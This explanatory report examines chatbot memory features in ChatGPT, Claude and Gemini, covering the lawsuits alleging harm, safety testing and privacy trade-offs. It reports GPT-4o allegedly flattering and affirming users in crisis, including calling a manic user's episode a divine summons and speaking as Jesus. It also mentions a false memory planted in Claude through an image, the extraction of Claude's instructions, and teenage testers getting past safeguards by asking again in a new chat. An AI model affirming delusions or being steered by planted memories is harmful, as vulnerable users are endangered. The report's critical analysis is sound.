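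Users can also save a temporary chat, which turns it into a regular chat that ChatGPT can draw on later if memory is on. Suppose Nora opens a temporary chat before mentioning her epilepsy, gets a useful training plan, and saves the chat to keep the plan. Her mention of epilepsy is then saved to her history too. She could avoid this by copying the plan into a new chat, provided the plan itself doesn't mention the condition.

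### Locked chats

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI began to release locked chats, which hide a conversation from other people who use or look at the same screen. A locked chat does not appear in the ordinary history or in search, and opening it requires a four-digit PIN or a method such as Face ID.

Tronco (2026) explains in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that locking a chat does not change how OpenAI handles it. The chat is not end-to-end encrypted, OpenAI keeps it for as long as before, and the user's training setting still applies. A link the user has already shared still works for everything written before the lock.

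ChatGPT can remember what a user writes after locking a chat, but only for use in other locked chats. Anything it remembered before the lock stays in ordinary memory. If Nora mentions her epilepsy and then locks the chat, her partner won't find the conversation in the sidebar, but ChatGPT may still bring up the condition in an ordinary chat while he is looking at her screen. To prevent that, she would have to lock the chat before mentioning the epilepsy.

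| Type of chat, with memory on | Uses existing memories | Adds to memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary, default | No | No, unless the user saves it |
| Temporary, personalized | Yes | No, unless the user saves it |
| Locked | At least those from other locked chats | Only for other locked chats, from messages after the lock |

A user who forgets the four-digit PIN can reset it, but this permanently deletes every locked chat, along with any memories that exist only there. OpenAI's support staff can't recover them. This is harsh but justified, because if a reset kept the chats, anyone who picked up Nora's unlocked phone might be able to choose a new PIN and read them.

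Nora can't combine the two protections, because ChatGPT doesn't let users lock a temporary chat. A temporary chat leaves little behind, although Tronco notes that OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. A locked chat stays in her account until she deletes it.

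## Lawsuits that blame memory for harm to users

In its 2025 post-mortem, OpenAI conceded that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Some users and families now suing the company claim that memory did far more damage, because ChatGPT used what it remembered to win the trust of people in a mental health crisis and keep them talking. No court seems to have decided whether this is true, and the accounts of individual users below come from their lawyers.

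### Which suits concern memory

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The *First Amended Complaint* by their law firm, Edelson PC, lists "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details" among the features that allegedly made Adam dependent on ChatGPT.

Seven more suits followed in November, blaming ChatGPT for suicides and severe mental health crises, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025). In one, Kate Fox is suing over the death of her husband, Joe Ceccanti, who developed delusions after GPT-4o came out. Her lawyers point to memory on their case page, Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, writing that OpenAI designed the model to track past conversations. In July 2026, Tech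 Justice Law helped file a suit with much more detail about memory on behalf of Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder.

The suits filed in October 2026 are mostly about issues other than memory. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly alleging that it called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon. Tech Justice Law blames a design that exploits users' vulnerabilities, but its announcement doesn't mention memory.

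### Michael Lines

Lines began using ChatGPT in 2023 for help with things like meal plans and powerlifting technique. By the autumn of 2024 he had a paid subscription and was asking for more personal advice. He told ChatGPT he had bipolar disorder and which medication he took. Memory was on by default, and he left it on.

In February 2025 Lines had a manic episode on a flight, and the crew diverted the plane. On 1 March he told ChatGPT that he believed he was "the son of man", and later in the conversation he said he was worried this was a delusion. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT replied that he might have a "divine calling" and that doubt was part of the journey. When he described the flight on 17 March, it called the incident "a sign, a summons", and within days it was speaking as Jesus. Lines attempted suicide at the end of March and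 spent almost two weeks in hospital.

His lawyers make two claims about memory. One is that GPT-4o built a "comprehensive psychiatric profile" of him and used it to keep him engaged. The other is that OpenAI already held enough information to recognise a crisis and did nothing with it. They give three main examples of ChatGPT recalling something:

| Date in 2025 | What ChatGPT allegedly recalled | Where it could have come from |
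|---|---|---|
| 22 March | That Lines had once carved a word into something, offered as proof that it was real | A saved memory, an earlier message in the same chat, or the model's invention |
| 8 April | Earlier conversations about his spiritual "unveiling" and his late mother | Saved memories or the same chat |
| 23 April | Stored information about him, in a reply that called his nerve pain proof of his divinity | Saved memories, the new background profile or the same chat |

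OpenAI didn't launch chat-history memory until 10 April, so unless Lines had early access, ChatGPT could carry only saved memories from one chat to another before his suicide attempt. These were short notes, so "comprehensive psychiatric profile" is probably an exaggeration for that period. But a short note can still do harm. If ChatGPT had saved a note that he had a divine mission, for instance, every new chat would have started from that belief.

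The reply of 23 April is a more plausible case of harm from the automatic profile. Lines was a paying customer in California with memory on, so he had probably received the upgrade by then. A profile based on his recent conversations would have drawn on weeks of religious delusion, and he couldn't have opened it to correct it. His lawyers say that replies like this one revived the delusions while he was trying to recover. But they don't quote the stored information, so it's impossible to tell whether ChatGPT took the idea from a profile or from something he had written a few minutes earlier.

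Another exchange suggests that memory wasn't the main problem. On 30 October 2025, shortly after OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, Lines asked to "speak with the I AM", and GPT-4o answered that it couldn't impersonate a divine being. His lawyers cite the reply as proof that the company could have prevented the harm all along. If memory was still on and nobody had cleared it, the reply also shows that ChatGPT could respond safely with his history available. But this is only one reply, and he had come out of the episode by then.

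### Adam Raine

Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for homework. Late that autumn he told it that he felt lonely and anxious, that he felt nothing after his grandmother and his dog died, and that he found it calming to know he could end his life. ChatGPT's memory recorded his age and that he had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". By March he was using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day.

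His parents say that ChatGPT also stored his values, tastes and philosophical beliefs, then used them to write replies that would appeal to him. They allege that it did this to seem like a confidant who understood him better than any person could. In one exchange, ChatGPT told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", whereas it had seen everything. A language model could claim to know a user this well even in a chat with no memory at all, if the user had just said that he was close only to his brother and ChatGPT.

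Adam died on 11 April 2025, the day after OpenAI launched chat-history memory, so the new feature could have affected at most his last day or so. Nearly all of the family's claims about memory concern saved memories.

As in the Lines case, the family also argues that OpenAI made too little use of what it knew. Edelson PC writes that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for signs of danger, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. Yet the lawyers say the model followed an instruction to assume good intentions and treated each new request as innocent. The software scored the last photograph he uploaded 0% for self-harm, although months of earlier messages made its meaning clear.

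The two accusations, one of too much memory and the other of too little, can both be true. A system can carry a user's nickname, beliefs and favourite subjects into every chat without ever responding more cautiously because of his diagnosis.

### OpenAI's answer and the state of the cases

OpenAI answered the Raine family's lawsuit in November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. His parents' complaint quotes a message in which he said the thoughts began when he was about 11.

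The company also blamed "misuse" of ChatGPT, since its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This argument is weaker, because safeguards are supposed to protect people in crisis. The 100 referrals to help are a stronger defense, but ChatGPT could still have given dangerous replies between them.

OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. None of these public answers specifically addresses the claims about memory.

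On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy approved a petition to coordinate 12 of the cases, so that one judge would handle them together, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Murphy's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Fox's case. Lines sued later, and his case has probably joined the others, as many of Tech Justice Law's cases have.

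By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In February, OpenAI had asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts came out in court (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). That request is reasonable, though any defendant would make it, because the most important records about memory are not public.

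The families blame the whole design of GPT-4o, including its human-like manner and flattery as well as its memory, so a jury could find the product defective without deciding what memory contributed.

### Four causes at the same time

Memory, very long chats, a sycophantic model and the user's illness occur together in these cases, and any of them could cause much of the harm.

Long chats can weaken a model's safeguards without any memory feature. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safety training can become less reliable as a conversation grows. The Raine family's lawyers point to test results in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for four hours a day will have both long chats and many saved memories.

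Sycophancy is just as hard to separate from memory. Both complaints quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was describing an update that it began releasing on 24 April 2025 and soon withdrew. Adam had died and Lines had attempted suicide before that release, and even the reply about nerve pain came a day before it. The admission is therefore poor evidence that the earlier version of GPT-4o was sycophantic, though the replies in the complaints suggest that it may well have been.

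Illness can also cause the kind of conversations that the lawsuits blame for it. Mania can make a person sleep less, write for hours and talk about religion, which gives the model more delusional material to store and affirm. Lines had his episode on the plane before ChatGPT produced most of the statements cited in the complaint. His lawyers reply that before March 2025 he had never had such an intense episode or any suicidal thoughts, and that he was not usually interested in religion. The illness and the chatbot's responses most likely made each other worse, in which case there may be no exact way to divide the blame between them.

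### Records that could separate them

A transcript shows what the user and ChatGPT wrote, but not what the software added to the model's input. To find out how memory affected a disputed reply, a court would need the full input for that reply, including any saved memories or profile text. It would also need to know which chat each message belonged to and which version of the model answered.

The plaintiffs may already have some of this. Lines's lawyers could search his data export, much as Dash and colleagues searched exports in their audit, to check whether ChatGPT ever saved his diagnosis or his belief that he was Jesus. Exports would help less with the background profile, so OpenAI would have to provide that record.

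If experts had the full inputs, they could rerun the same model with one part removed. Suppose a dangerous reply appears in 40% of runs with the original input, in 30% without the memories and in 5% without the earlier messages in the chat. Memory would have made some difference, but the earlier messages would have made much more. Because the model's answers vary, this takes many runs. With 100 runs of each version, the gap between 40% and 30% would have a standard error of nearly seven percentage points and could easily be due to chance. With 500 runs of each, the standard error would be about three points. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so these tests are possible only if the company kept the exact versions.

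The method can miss some of memory's effect, however many times the experiment is run. If memory shaped an early reply, that reply becomes part of the chat, and the experiment would attribute its influence on later replies to the long chat instead of to memory. Experts could avoid this by having a model play the user and running whole conversations from the start, with and without memory. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had begun to simulate long mental health conversations, but it didn't say whether the simulated users had memories.

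Neither experiment can show what Adam or Lines would have done after a different reply. The best evidence on that question would come from comparing large groups of users. OpenAI released chat-history memory to different groups at different times, so it could check whether signs of crisis rose more in groups that had just received the feature than in groups that didn't have it yet. The groups differ because people choose whether to pay or opt in, but the change within each group would still be informative.

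OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that around 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. (Lines's lawyers put this at about 800,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, but 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000.) A group of a million users would include about 700 such people in a week, and comparing two groups of that size could detect a difference of roughly 10% in that number. OpenAI has far more users than this comparison needs. Measuring the signs reliably is harder, since OpenAI warns that small differences in how it counts such rare conversations can change the numbers significantly.

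### Using earlier chats to notice a crisis

Giving ChatGPT less memory, at least for people who are unwell, might reduce these harms if memory helped to cause them, but it could also make some crises harder to see. Without memory, someone who asks about a passage of scripture in a new chat looks like any other curious user. If ChatGPT's memory shows that he has bipolar disorder, recently had a manic episode and thinks the passage is about him, the same question is a warning sign. Both lawsuits depend on this argument when they accuse OpenAI of ignoring what it had stored.

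OpenAI now uses earlier chats in this way, though not through ordinary memory. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for safety work. ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious risk, for now suicide, self-harm or harm to others. It may then refuse to give certain details, try to calm the situation or point the user to help. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says they are not for personalization. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a note and how long the model should consider it.

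The company published some results from its own tests, which used conversations written to resemble high-risk situations:

| Test | Improvement in safe responses |
|---|---|
| One long chat, suicide and self-harm | 50% |
| One long chat, harm to others | 16% |
| Several chats, suicide and self-harm (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% |
| Several chats, harm to others (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 52% |

This is the best published evidence that information from earlier chats can protect people, and it's more than OpenAI has published about the risks of ordinary memory. But it gives no starting rates, so readers can't tell how safe the replies became. If 39% is a relative improvement, safe responses could have risen from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. The tests also measure only ChatGPT's replies, so they can't show whether fewer people came to harm.

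OpenAI also had the notes themselves scored in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is a little worrying because, if the scale starts at 1, it could mean that most notes had small flaws, or that about one in six was completely wrong and the rest were perfect.

Errors are important here because nearly everyone the system checks is not in danger. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The share of flagged users who are really at risk is then

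(0.9 × 0.0015) / (0.9 × 0.0015 + 0.01 × 0.9985) ≈ 0.12.

So about seven in eight of the people it flags would be flagged wrongly, perhaps including novelists, nurses and people worried about a friend. The detection rates are invented, but screening for any rare condition has this problem. False alarms are tolerable if the only consequence is a more careful answer, but much less so if the note stays in the user's profile for years or leads the company to call the police.

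OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes. That is reassuring for most people, but an average over ordinary chats would barely reflect the annoyance of the few users the system had wrongly flagged.

Keeping these notes also reduces users' privacy. In 2024, OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user asked, and a note about suicidal thoughts is among the most sensitive health details. The case for an exception is strong, since people in crisis are unlikely to ask ChatGPT to record that they are. But OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement how long it keeps the notes, whether users can read or correct them, or whether it still writes them when memory is off.

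## Claude's memory, released in stages from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic introduced automatic memory for Claude in September 2025, more than a year after OpenAI did so for ChatGPT. By then OpenAI had admitted that memory could make sycophancy worse, and the Raine family had sued OpenAI. Anthropic moved more slowly, releasing memory first to workplace users, then to individual subscribers and finally to free users. It also named specific dangers it had tested for, though it seems to have published no results.

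### From search to a list of topics

In August 2025, Claude gained only the ability to search past chats. Willison (2025), in *Claude Memory*, reports Shlok Khemani's findings on how it worked. Claude started each conversation with nothing loaded from earlier ones and searched the original chats only when the user asked. It wrote no summaries, so it couldn't turn a passing remark into a lasting description of someone.

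Automatic memory followed on 11 September. Claude now wrote a summary of what it knew about the user, updated it daily and used it in every new chat outside projects. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* announced this for the Team and Enterprise plans, which companies buy for their staff, but its *Release notes* (2026) date the Enterprise release a week later. Max subscribers got memory on 23 October, and subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan got it over the next two weeks. Free users got it on 2 March 2026. On 10 July Anthropic replaced the daily summary with separate entries that Claude updates during a conversation, and on 25 August it added a setting for sensitive topics.

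### Why workplaces came first

Anthropic gave its reason near the end of the launch post. It said that memory "introduces new safety considerations", that it had designed the feature for work while "avoiding sensitive conversations and topics", and that it would keep testing before giving memory to more people. It didn't explain why memory would be safer at work. Presumably people there ask mostly about projects and clients, so a memory built around work is less likely to record an illness or a family quarrel.

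There was also a commercial reason. The post advertises memory to sales teams as a way to keep track of clients across deals. VentureBeat's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Team and Enterprise, incognito for all* lists the Team plan at $30 or $150 per person per month.

In offices, the risk is that memory carries one client's secrets into a document for another. To prevent this, Anthropic gave each project a separate memory and kept project chats out of the general summary. It called these boundaries a "safety guardrail". They don't separate two clients whom Nora discusses in the same project, so the protection depends on users keeping each client's work in its own project.

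Anthropic also introduced incognito chats for all users, including those on free plans. On a work account, Claude's memory excludes these chats, but the organisation's owners can still obtain them through a data export, and Anthropic keeps them for at least 30 days. The launch post recommends incognito chats for "sensitive brainstorming" and says only that the usual retention settings apply. If Nora used one at work to ask about her epilepsy medication, someone at her company might be able to read it.

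Both measures limit how far a user's own information spreads, but neither stops outside content from planting a false memory. Rehberger used an image to do this with Opus 4.7 in April 2026.

### What Anthropic said it had tested

Anthropic said that it ran extensive tests on "sensitive wellbeing-related topics and edge cases" before the October release. According to the statement quoted in BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers*, the tests covered whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns in conversations, lead to "over-accommodation", or help people get round Claude's safeguards.

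The first could happen if Claude remembered the strict calorie limit of someone with an eating disorder and planned every meal around it. Over-accommodation presumably means adapting to users so much that Claude stops correcting them, which is close to sycophancy. A user could try to get around safeguards by having Claude remember that he is a doctor, then asking about lethal doses a week later.

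Anthropic chose its questions well. In all three cases, earlier chats make a later answer worse, which a test on a blank account can't detect. The first two also resemble what the plaintiffs in the lawsuits say ChatGPT did.

Anthropic admitted that it had found problems. Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade* quotes it as saying that some of Claude's responses "needed refinement" and that it had made "targeted adjustments to how memory functions". Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* says the testing was meant "to confirm that memory wouldn't" cause these harms. That wording makes the result sound better than it was, because Anthropic had asked whether memory could cause them and then had to change how it worked.

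Anthropic doesn't seem to have published its method, any numbers or a list of the adjustments. Outsiders therefore don't know how long the test users' histories were, how often Claude went wrong before and after the changes, or whether a bad result would have delayed the release. The quoted statements don't include a date for the adjustments either. If Anthropic made them after 11 September, its business customers used the unadjusted version for up to six weeks.

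### Looking for results in the system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out a week after the August redesign and is more than 200 pages long. Its table of contents has headings for suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, child safety and prompt injection, but none for the memory feature. Three weeks later, in the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic described that model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5, without mentioning memory. The Fable 5.2 card, from November, appears to have the same main chapters, judging by the section numbers in the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

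The contents lists don't rule out a test of memory, which could be under another heading. The memory heading may be missing simply because a system card describes a model, while memory is part of the app around it.

But the Fable 5.1 card contains a reason to test the two together. When Anthropic tried Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, the safety instructions that the site adds to the input improved how the model handled harmful requests. So text added from a user's memory could plausibly make the model safer or less safe.

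Anthropic does publish numbers on related subjects. In Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users*, from December 2025, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of requests that involved a clear risk, such as someone in crisis asking about methods of self-harm. Suppose a full memory doubled the failure rate from 1.4% to 2.8%. The score would then be 97.2%, which still looks excellent and happens to be what the older Opus 4.1 got. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level, Anthropic would need about

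*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.986 × 0.014 + 0.972 × 0.028) / 0.014² ≈ 1,640

test requests with memory and as many without. That is a modest number for an automated test.

Anthropic appears to have looked for the right problems, found some and made at least one change before individual subscribers got the feature. What it has published doesn't show whether the changes worked or whether Claude's memory is safer than ChatGPT's. The lack of published numbers is not evidence that the testing was poor.

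### The instructions that came with memory

Some of the adjustments may be visible in Claude's instructions, which a user called Janbam extracted in October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* reports that the instructions told Claude to use a memory only when it was relevant to the question, and to ignore sensitive facts unless the user asked for them or a safe answer depended on them. They also told Claude to keep a professional emotional distance and to watch for signs of dependency, such as the remark "talking to you helps". Anthropic hasn't said whether these were the adjustments it meant.

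Mowshowitz liked the first part but called the second "kind of terrible". Sonnet 4.5, the model in use at the time, was already among the least sycophantic, and limits on chat length gave further protection. Someone who says talking helps is usually fine, and a colder reply could do more harm than good. Mowshowitz suggested leaving ordinary conversations alone and having a separate program check for dangerous ones, but conceded that people inside Anthropic may know of problems that outsiders don't.

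The objection to that phrase is convincing. But memory can also reveal dependence that no single chat would show. "Talking to you helps" means little if a user says it one evening, but more if they have said it every night for three months and have stopped mentioning friends. Instructing Claude to look for that pattern would make more sense than instructing it to react to the phrase. Anthropic could have used its test results to answer much of the criticism, by showing how often Claude fostered dependence without the instruction and how often it was needlessly distant with it.

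### An outside test with teenage accounts

Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates technology for families, tested Claude in January and February 2026 using accounts representing users aged 13 to 17, with memory both on and off. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18 but relies on them to give their real age. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that Claude did well within a single conversation. When testers showed signs of suicidal thoughts, it offered crisis resources and refused to give details about harmful substances, even if they changed the subject.

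Testers could get the details by asking again in a new chat, even with memory on. Common Sense Media concluded that Claude's memory "had holes" where safety was concerned, but it didn't report how often asking in a new chat worked. The results with memory on presumably come from Pro accounts, because free users got memory only after the testing ended.

Anthropic's October tests checked whether remembering could cause harm, but here the harm came from not remembering, which is also what the Lines and Raine lawsuits allege about ChatGPT. The instructions allowed Claude to use sensitive facts when safety required it, but Claude couldn't do so if the summary had left them out. Common Sense Media didn't establish whether such an omission was the cause.

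It also objected that teenagers could edit the summary to remove their age or a sensitive conversation, and then get less cautious answers. The right to delete such things is probably worth the risk for adults, but it's harder to justify for children. A company could, however, keep its estimate of a user's age separate from the memories the user can edit.

### The August 2026 rules

Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* sets out the new rules. Claude doesn't save sensitive topics unless the user turns on a setting for them. The announcement lists health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity, along with "other similar areas". Even with the setting on, Claude never saves government identity numbers, criminal history, immigration status or anything that violates Anthropic's usage policy. The help article adds financial account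 numbers to the list of things Claude never saves. Claude is supposed to tell the user when it can't save something for this reason.

Users who allow Claude to remember sensitive topics see a notice every time it saves one. Older versions of the mobile app can't show the notice, so Claude saves nothing sensitive there. If the user later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive entries it has saved.

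As written, this is much stronger than OpenAI's 2024 statement that it was steering ChatGPT away from health details, because it gives users a stated default, a switch and a list of exceptions. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how often Claude makes mistakes in applying it. Some cases will be hard because Claude saves "the people and places in your work and life". An entry saying that Nora sees Dr Khan at the neurology clinic on Thursdays reveals her epilepsy almost as clearly as naming it would. A husband's name can similarly reveal a man's sexual orientation. Claude's data exports include memory, so researchers could check for such entries by collecting donated exports, as Dash and colleagues did for ChatGPT.

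The default also has a drawback. If Claude treats suicidal thoughts as a health topic, its memory of most users will not include them, and the gap that Common Sense Media found may remain. OpenAI tries to avoid this with safety summaries that it keeps separate from ordinary memory.

Anthropic also extended memory to Claude Cowork, its tool for office work such as preparing reports and spreadsheets. Something Nora mentions in a chat can now influence an update that Cowork drafts for her manager. A misplaced detail is more likely to embarrass her in a document than in a chat, because she could send the document without reading it carefully and the whole office could see it.

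### From "fully optional" to on by default

In September 2025 Anthropic called memory "fully optional", and in October MacRumors' *Anthropic Brings Automatic Memory to Claude Pro and Max Users* (2025) still described it as opt-in. By 25 August 2026 it was on by default for individuals, though anyone can turn it off. Anthropic's release notes first mention this default in August, but it may have changed earlier. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement what happened to people who had left memory off under the old rule.

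The rules changed again within three months, as the help article from late November shows:

| | Autumn 2025 | 25 August 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Off until the user turned it on | On | On |
| Members of organisations | Off until the user turned it on | Off until the user turns it on | On in most organisations created since 31 October, off in older ones |
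| Sensitive topics | Avoided by design, with no setting | Left out unless the user allows them | Left out unless the user allows them |
| Project memory | Separate | Separate | Shared with ordinary chats unless the user separates it |

The change to projects weakens what Anthropic had called a safety guardrail. According to Anthropic, Claude can now use a project's memory in ordinary chats, and the general memory inside projects. It still doesn't use one project's memory directly in another. But if a detail from one project comes up in an ordinary chat and Claude saves it to the general memory, Claude can then use it in another project. A user who wants the old separation has to turn off "Use account memory" for the project. Anthropic's release notes up to 12 November have no entry for this change, and by then Anthropic had removed the sentence about defaults from its 25 August entry.

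Employees also lost some control. In August, when an organisation's owner turned memory off, Anthropic deleted everyone's entries immediately. In November it kept them, and employees couldn't see or delete them in their settings while memory was off. This protects people from losing months of useful entries if the owner turns memory off by mistake, but an employee who wants to delete an entry may have to wait until the owner turns memory back on.

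Some later changes give users more protection. Users can now turn memory off for one chat before sending the first message, although Claude can still find that chat later through search. Personal Finance, which Anthropic launched in November, connects Claude to a user's bank accounts. Once Claude has used those accounts in a chat, it is supposed to save nothing from that chat and never search it. This rule is safer than sorting by topic, because the software doesn't have to judge whether a sentence is sensitive.

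### What each stage could reveal

Anthropic could learn from the search function whether Claude found the right old chat and whether people wanted it to, but it could learn little about the dangers of a written profile because the function didn't create one.

The workplace stage was better suited to finding leaks between projects, outdated facts and problems with deletion. Companies have staff who look for these problems and contracts that give them a reason to complain. If something had gone badly wrong, Anthropic could have stopped the rollout before memory reached everyone else. The main advantage of a staged rollout is that it limits how many people are exposed to an early mistake, however well or badly the developer tests.

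Office users are a poor guide to how people in distress will use memory. Adam Raine and Michael Lines, for example, both had personal accounts. Office users have good reason not to confide in Claude at work, because their employer may be able to export their chats. They also tend to use it for tasks with a clear end.

Even a careful review of the workplace stage could have missed such cases. Suppose explicit signs of suicidal planning are a tenth as common on work accounts as in OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.15%, and a company reviews a week of chats from 10,000 people. The chance that it finds no one is

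(1 − 0.00015)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22.

At OpenAI's rate it would expect about 15 people, still too few to tell whether memory made Claude's answers to them worse. A company therefore has to test for rare crises using simulated users with long histories. Anthropic apparently understood this, since the tests it described in October were about wellbeing and came before the release to individuals.

In the October stage, Anthropic extended memory to people with personal accounts, but only those who paid and chose to turn it on. They were probably more interested in memory than most users and more likely to know where to edit it. Free users got access in March, four months later, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published what it learned in between.

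The redesign then changed the feature these people had been trying. Under the old system, something Nora said in the morning would usually reach the summary only at the next daily update. Now it can affect her next chat within minutes, so a false belief during a manic episode could spread faster, although a correction would too. This time Anthropic moved individual users first, and at the end of August it was still offering Enterprise customers the old design. Data-retention contracts probably explain the order, but it meant that the people most likely to confide in Claude got the new design before some workplaces did.

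Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* notes that users had been able to see their memories by topic for a few weeks before the sensitive-topics setting arrived. It is unclear how the new system handled health information during those weeks.

Turning memory on by default was a further stage of the release, because it added people who had never thought about the feature. Anthropic could have measured the effect of the default by first turning memory on for a random share of new accounts. If those accounts had then differed from the other new accounts in complaints, deletions or signs of dependence by more than chance would produce, Anthropic could have attributed the difference to the default.

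## Gemini's access to mail, photos and search history, and launches by Meta, xAI and Microsoft

ChatGPT and Claude mostly remember what people type to them. On 14 January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini also draw on a user's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search records. People made those records for other purposes, often years before they had an assistant. Nora chose to mention her epilepsy to a chatbot, but she didn't mean to inform an assistant when she emailed her neurologist or looked up a side effect.

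Gemini could already look things up in some of these apps. According to Fortune, the new feature could also reason across a user's data and offer insights unprompted. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes asking for his minivan's tyre size while in line at a tyre shop. Gemini found the family's road trips to Oklahoma in Google Photos and suggested an all-weather tyre as well as one for daily driving. It then read the van's number plate from a picture.

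### Gemini's earlier chat memory

Gemini's first memory feature, a list of saved memories, launched for subscribers in November 2024, according to Google's release notes. They could ask the assistant to remember things and, from February 2025, to look back at past chats. In March, Google added an experimental option to use Search history, which users had to turn on.

In August 2025, Google added automatic chat-history memory to Gemini and turned it on by default. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* explains how memory might help with a birthday party or a YouTube channel, but mentions no safety tests. The same post introduced temporary chats, which Google keeps for up to 72 hours. Google extended the memory to all users in Canada in 2026, again on by default, according to its *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*.

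Google chose the opposite default for connected apps. Users have to turn on Personal Intelligence and can choose which apps to connect. The distinction is sensible because people who open a chatbot expect it to read their chats but not their mail.

### Fitting a mailbox into the model

A language model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, a limit called its context window. Gemini 3, the model Google used at launch, has a window of one million tokens, or around 1,500 pages. Venkatachary (2026) explains in *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's technical paper on the feature, that a user's e-mails and photos often exceed this limit "by orders of magnitude".

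Suppose Nora has received 30 e-mails a day for ten years, averaging 400 tokens, and has 20,000 photos that take up 1,000 tokens each. Her data come to

30 × 400 × 3,650 + 20,000 × 1,000 ≈ 64 million tokens,

so Gemini could read less than 2% of them at once. It has to choose, and the paper describes how it does so when a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip.

The system first separates general questions, which get a quick answer without personal data, from personal ones. For a personal question, the model searches the connected apps. Here it looks for the hotel booking and the flight's arrival time, then for old restaurant bookings that show what the user likes. The search builds on dense retrieval, a method that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare a question *q* with a document *d*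 is

similarity(*q*, *d*) = *q* · *d* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖),

which is close to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A search for "places to eat" can then find a booking at a trattoria even if the two have no words in common. Lastly, a step that Google calls "context packing" selects and condenses what the searches found, and the model writes its answer from that.

Google doesn't explain how context packing decides what to keep. This matters because one e-mail can cancel the meaning of another. In an example from the paper, Gemini recommends the next book in a series because the user bought the first, although the user returned it the next day. If the search found each relevant e-mail 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would miss the return notice in one out of ten cases where it found the order confirmation, and nothing in the model's input would suggest a mistake. A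 larger context window wouldn't help if the search missed the return notice.

### What Google tested and what it intended

Google was more open about likely errors than OpenAI was when it rebuilt ChatGPT's memory five months later. Woodward wrote that Google had tested the feature "extensively to minimize mistakes" and warned users about over-personalization, the use of remembered facts where they are irrelevant, wrong or unwelcome. Venkatachary lists eight kinds of error. For example, Gemini might plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner, or treat a graduate programme's deadline as past when it isn't.

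But neither document gives an error rate. Google's disclosures also mix things it had observed with things it hoped for:

| Disclosure | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|
| Connected apps are off by default, and the user chooses them | A setting that anyone with access can check |
| Gemini mistakes another person's preferences for the user's | Seen in testing, with no rate |
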